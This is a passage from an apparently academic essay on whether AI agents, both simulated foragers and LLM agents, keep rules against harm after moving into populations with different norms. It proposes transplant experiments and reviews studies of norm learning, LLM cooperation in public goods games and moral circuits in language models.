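The ringed-berry design has a less obvious version of this problem. The experimenter chose which acts mark a forager, and so in effect decided that the home population would ban theft. To learn whether interaction can produce the ban, the experimenter would have to stop marking anyone and let each population settle on what to punish, as groups did with Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier. If most populations then banned theft but had different food taboos, we would have much better evidence that living together favours rules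 against harm.

Training text is another source of restraint for language models. An LLM agent might learn in its home population to begin each message with "gramblix" and to report its earnings honestly, then drop the word after a move but stay honest. Its training text contained many condemnations of lying but no rule about "gramblix". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) and *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) both discuss what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. A model that gives acceptable moral answers may be reproducing patterns from its training text rather than reasoning about the case.

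An experimenter can separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of harm by testing four acts:

| | Familiar from text | Invented for the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Harms someone** | Lying about shared earnings | Humming near a crystal, which makes its owner lose points |
| **Harms nobody** | Leaving out a greeting | Leaving out "gramblix" |

The home population avoids all four acts, and the hosts do all of them. If familiarity explains what the newcomer keeps, it will go on greeting its hosts but start humming near crystals. If harm explains it, the newcomer will drop both openings and avoid both harms.

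That would be good evidence that the model responds to harm, but not that it learned to do so through interaction. The model could be applying what it had read about hurting people to a harm nobody has written about. To find out what interaction teaches by itself, researchers need agents that never learned from human text, such as the foragers.

### Rules that seem to apply to everyone

Newcomers might also have learned which rules apply widely without learning why. *Rational learners and parochial norms* proposes that people infer a rule's scope from the evidence. According to May's *Review of Nichols*, the philosopher Shaun Nichols holds the similar view that learners tend to give a rule a narrow scope unless they receive evidence to the contrary. Researchers often explain narrow rules instead by a tribal bias that leads people to assume a rule covers only the group in which they saw it.

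A learner can infer a rule's scope statistically. Consider a learner that sees five punished thefts, all by members of group A. If the rule also covered an equally large group B, whose members stole just as often, the chance that all five thieves came from A would be 1 in 32, compared with certainty if the rule covered only A. The evidence therefore favours the narrow rule by 32 to 1, but a single punished thief from B would disprove the narrow rule. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, found that people also use consensus about a moral claim to infer whether it is universally true.

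Foragers might grow up meeting visitors from many populations, none of which take ringed berries but which prefer different colours. They would then have good evidence that the ban on theft is universal and their colour preference is local, whether or not theft hurts anyone. The experimenter can reverse the pattern so that visitors all prefer blue but differ on whether they steal. If newcomers then keep their colour preference and start to steal, how widespread each rule had seemed determined which one they kept. Foragers that never met an outsider before the move can't have learned a rule's scope this way, but a language model could have learned it from its training text.

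### Hosts with different vulnerabilities

A newcomer could pass all these tests by following a slightly longer rule, such as never taking a ringed berry while its owner is around. Changing what harms its hosts would better test whether the newcomer tracks harm.

Psychologists have tried this with people. In *Intention, Act, and Outcome in Behavioral Prediction and Moral Judgment* (1996), 72 children aged three to five and 24 undergraduates judged acts, some of them set in an imaginary world where hitting causes pleasure. At every age, most participants judged whether an act was acceptable only by its outcome. *Children's judgments of psychological harm in normal and noncanonical situations* (2001) reports that even three-year-olds thought it wrong to frighten or embarrass someone against their will, including when the victim's reaction was unusual.

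For the foragers, the experimenter could create hosts that gain 8 points when someone takes their ringed berries, because picking helps the bush. The same hosts would lose 8 points when someone crosses their patch of moss, which is a shortcut to food and was harmless to cross in the newcomer's home population.

| | Newcomer that tracks losses | Newcomer with a fixed list of forbidden acts |
|---|---|---|
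| **Ringed berry** | Takes it | Leaves it |
| **Patch of moss** | Learns to walk round it | Keeps crossing it |

A newcomer that passed this test would resemble a driver who changes sides of the road to avoid hitting anyone. A newcomer might fail because it didn't understand its new surroundings, so the experimenter should check whether it can predict which acts will make a host lose points before concluding that it doesn't respond to harm. The three-year-olds in the 1996 study had trouble predicting what someone would do in the world where hitting causes pleasure, although most participants their age still judged acts by their outcomes.

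The newcomer also can't see points, only signs of them. At home, a robbed owner flashes, so the newcomer may have learned to avoid making others flash. To test this, the experimenter can make hosts flash when they gain points and slow down when they lose them. If the newcomer avoids causing flashes but still leaves its hosts too slow to find food, it was responding to the flashes.

### When punishment does more harm than theft

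Enforcing a rule against harm can itself cause harm. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) lists physical harm among the informal sanctions people use, along with criticism and exclusion. In the foragers' world, a theft takes away 8 points and a hit takes away 35, so shooting a thief reduces total harm only if it prevents at least five further thefts.

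Punishment can also distort the measure of restraint. In the earlier example, the newcomer's thefts caused 40 points of losses and its retention ratio was 0.86. If it had also shot two thieves, it would have caused 110 points of losses and its ratio would have fallen to 0.36, although it stole no more. The experimenter should report losses from theft and from punishment separately.

A newcomer that shoots thieves may be preventing harm, or it may be enforcing its home rules out of habit. To tell which, the experimenter can remove the reward for hitting offenders, then let the newcomer punish hosts both for stealing and for eating red berries. Some hosts should be able to learn from punishment, while others have frozen networks and can't. If the newcomer shoots to limit harm, it should ignore hosts that eat red berries and stop shooting frozen hosts once it has seen that they don't change.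 If it shoots both thieves and berry eaters whether or not they change, it is still enforcing the norms of its home population and harming its hosts by doing so.

### Leibo and colleagues' alternative

The conjecture that newcomers adopt existing norms comes from a theory that could explain a positive result without giving harm any special role. Leibo and colleagues call behaviour normative when a widely shared convention of approval and disapproval encourages it, and they don't define moral rules separately. They accept that some norms, such as those that cooperation depends on, probably aren't arbitrary, but they hold that the way norms arise does little to constrain their content.

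In the longer 2024 version, Leibo and colleagues treat moral language as a form of sanctioning, in which calling a rule moral means claiming it is very important and applies widely. They mention Turiel's suggestion that every culture may need rules that limit harm. They find it plausible that such rules make a society more stable, but take no position on whether the rules are universal.

The theory can still explain why one rule survives a move and another doesn't. It distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state in words, from implicit norms, which they can't state precisely. An agent stores newly learned explicit norms in memory, while repetition builds implicit norms into its network's weights. Implicit norms change slowly and hardly respond to argument. Leibo and colleagues suggest in the 2024 version that people experience their most ingrained moral norms as unconditional because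 these norms take precedence over others. On this account, a newcomer would keep a taboo on red berries as firmly as a moral norm if the two were equally ingrained.

This suggests a direct test against Turiel's view. An experimenter could train a colour preference into an LLM agent's weights over many episodes, but give it a ban on some invented harm only as a recent memory. If depth of habit determines which norms persist, the agent should keep the colour preference and start causing the invented harm. The opposite result would be hard to explain unless the agent had some sensitivity to harm.

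The conjecture itself is harder to refute. The 2024 version assumes that the newcomer recognises which acts are sanctions and that its network resembles those of its hosts. As an example of someone not recognising sanctions, Leibo and colleagues cite the anthropologist Briggs, who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada. She missed repeated warnings about showing emotion in public, and her hosts had to resort to stronger ones. Foragers from separate training runs may not meet either assumption, so if they kept their restraint, this would be weak evidence against the conjecture.

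A convincing counterexample would be an agent that refuses to steal even though its hosts, built from the same model, punish anyone who leaves a ringed berry untouched. The agent would have to adopt other rules that the hosts enforce with the same sanctions, yet still refuse to steal long after the rest of its behaviour had settled. Even then, a defender of the theory could reply that the model had absorbed disapproval of theft from its training text. Answering that objection would require an experiment with a harm that is absent from the text.

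### Different causes of the same cooperation

*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) shows that observing cooperation doesn't reveal what sustains it. In the study, 12 LLM agents played a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. Each agent received 10 points per round, and the shared pot grew by 60 per cent, so an agent got back only 0.4 points for each point it contributed, while the other three gained 0.4 each.

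The researchers then ran an ablation, removing parts of the system to see what each one does. They varied whether agents privately stated what others typically gave and what one ought to give, whether agents talked before contributing, and whether they rated one another. The ratings influenced which agents played together later.

With GPT-4o mini, talking raised the average contribution by 2.33 points when agents didn't state their expectations, but had no reliable effect when they did. An experimenter who removed only the conversation from the full system would have wrongly concluded that talking couldn't support cooperation. Similarly, in a transplant, if punishment and the hosts' example can each sustain a habit, removing just one may change nothing. The experimenter should therefore remove possible causes together as well as separately.

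Models that cooperated also seemed to respond to different expectations. Mistral agents changed their next contribution by 0.66 points for each point they fell short of what they thought one ought to give, but by only 0.13 points for each point of difference from what they thought was typical. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 0.01 and 0.10. These numbers are only a rough guide to what drove the agents. GPT-4o mini did not say what one ought to contribute in a quarter of cases, and all agents saw their earlier answers when making later decisions, so asking the questions could change their behaviour.

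Muralidharan and colleagues also replaced four of the 12 agents with newcomers whose prompts gave them a standard half as high as the group's. The gap between the newcomers' contributions and the group's almost disappeared within five rounds when they joined after 20 rounds, but some of it remained when they joined after ten. This fits the conjecture that newcomers adopt existing norms, and suggests that they do so faster when the norm is well established. But these newcomers became more generous, so we can't infer from this result whether a generous agent would learn to harm others.

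### Whether tracking harm is a moral concept

A newcomer that spared its hosts in all of these experiments might still lack a moral concept. Its behaviour would be general, but arithmetic also holds in every population and has no moral content. Tracking harm isn't enough either, because a sadist also tracks other people's pain. The newcomer could avoid causing losses much as it avoids walking into walls, without classing theft as wrong.

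In the abstract of a 2015 paper on PhilArchive, Victor Kumar argues that people think of moral judgements as serious, general, independent of authority and objective. A forager's conduct can't show whether it regards a rule as objective.

A relativist would reply that a moral rule doesn't have to be general. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* describes moral relativism as the view that some moral judgements are true only relative to specific frameworks. On that view, a newcomer that adopted its hosts' rules might be doing what is right among them, so a negative result wouldn't show that it lacked a moral concept. We can't settle the matter by asking what people ordinarily believe, because according to Moss et al. (2025) they treat some moral questions as objective and others as relative.

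Treating rules as universal can also be useful for reasons unrelated to harm. In the simulations in *The meta-wisdom of crowds* (2021), populations whose members tended towards universalism solved coordination problems faster and earned more in total than populations that tended towards relativism, but the universalist populations also entrenched inequalities and eliminated diversity. A tendency to apply rules everywhere could spread because it helps groups coordinate, even when the rules are unfair.

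*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* describes how researchers looked inside 14 language models to see whether the models handle moral matters separately. The researchers used pairs of phrases that differed in a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. They took one attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier words, copied its output from one phrase to the other, and measured how much the model's verdict changed. The heads they had identified as important for moral verdicts mattered just as much for verdicts about prudence, manners, taste and evidence. Removing those heads weakened the models' preference for the better phrase by a fifth to a quarter, whether the pair was moral or not.

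The models could still tell the categories apart, and picked the same standard as human annotators for 81 to 92 per cent of the prompts. In seven of the eight models tested, removing information about the category weakened moral preferences by 2 to 11 per cent and other preferences less or not at all. The models also often gave more weight to harming others than to the same harm to oneself. An LLM agent could therefore use largely the same components to judge both restraint and a convention, but keep its restraint and drop the convention because it gives harm more weight.

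These models had at most 14 billion parameters, and they judged phrases rather than acting among other agents. An experimenter could extend the method by removing the same heads from an LLM agent after a transplant. If the agent then started to harm its hosts but still followed their conventions, the heads would matter more for its restraint than for its adaptation to local custom. If it also stopped following their conventions, the heads would probably serve social judgement in general, as they seemed to when the models judged phrases.
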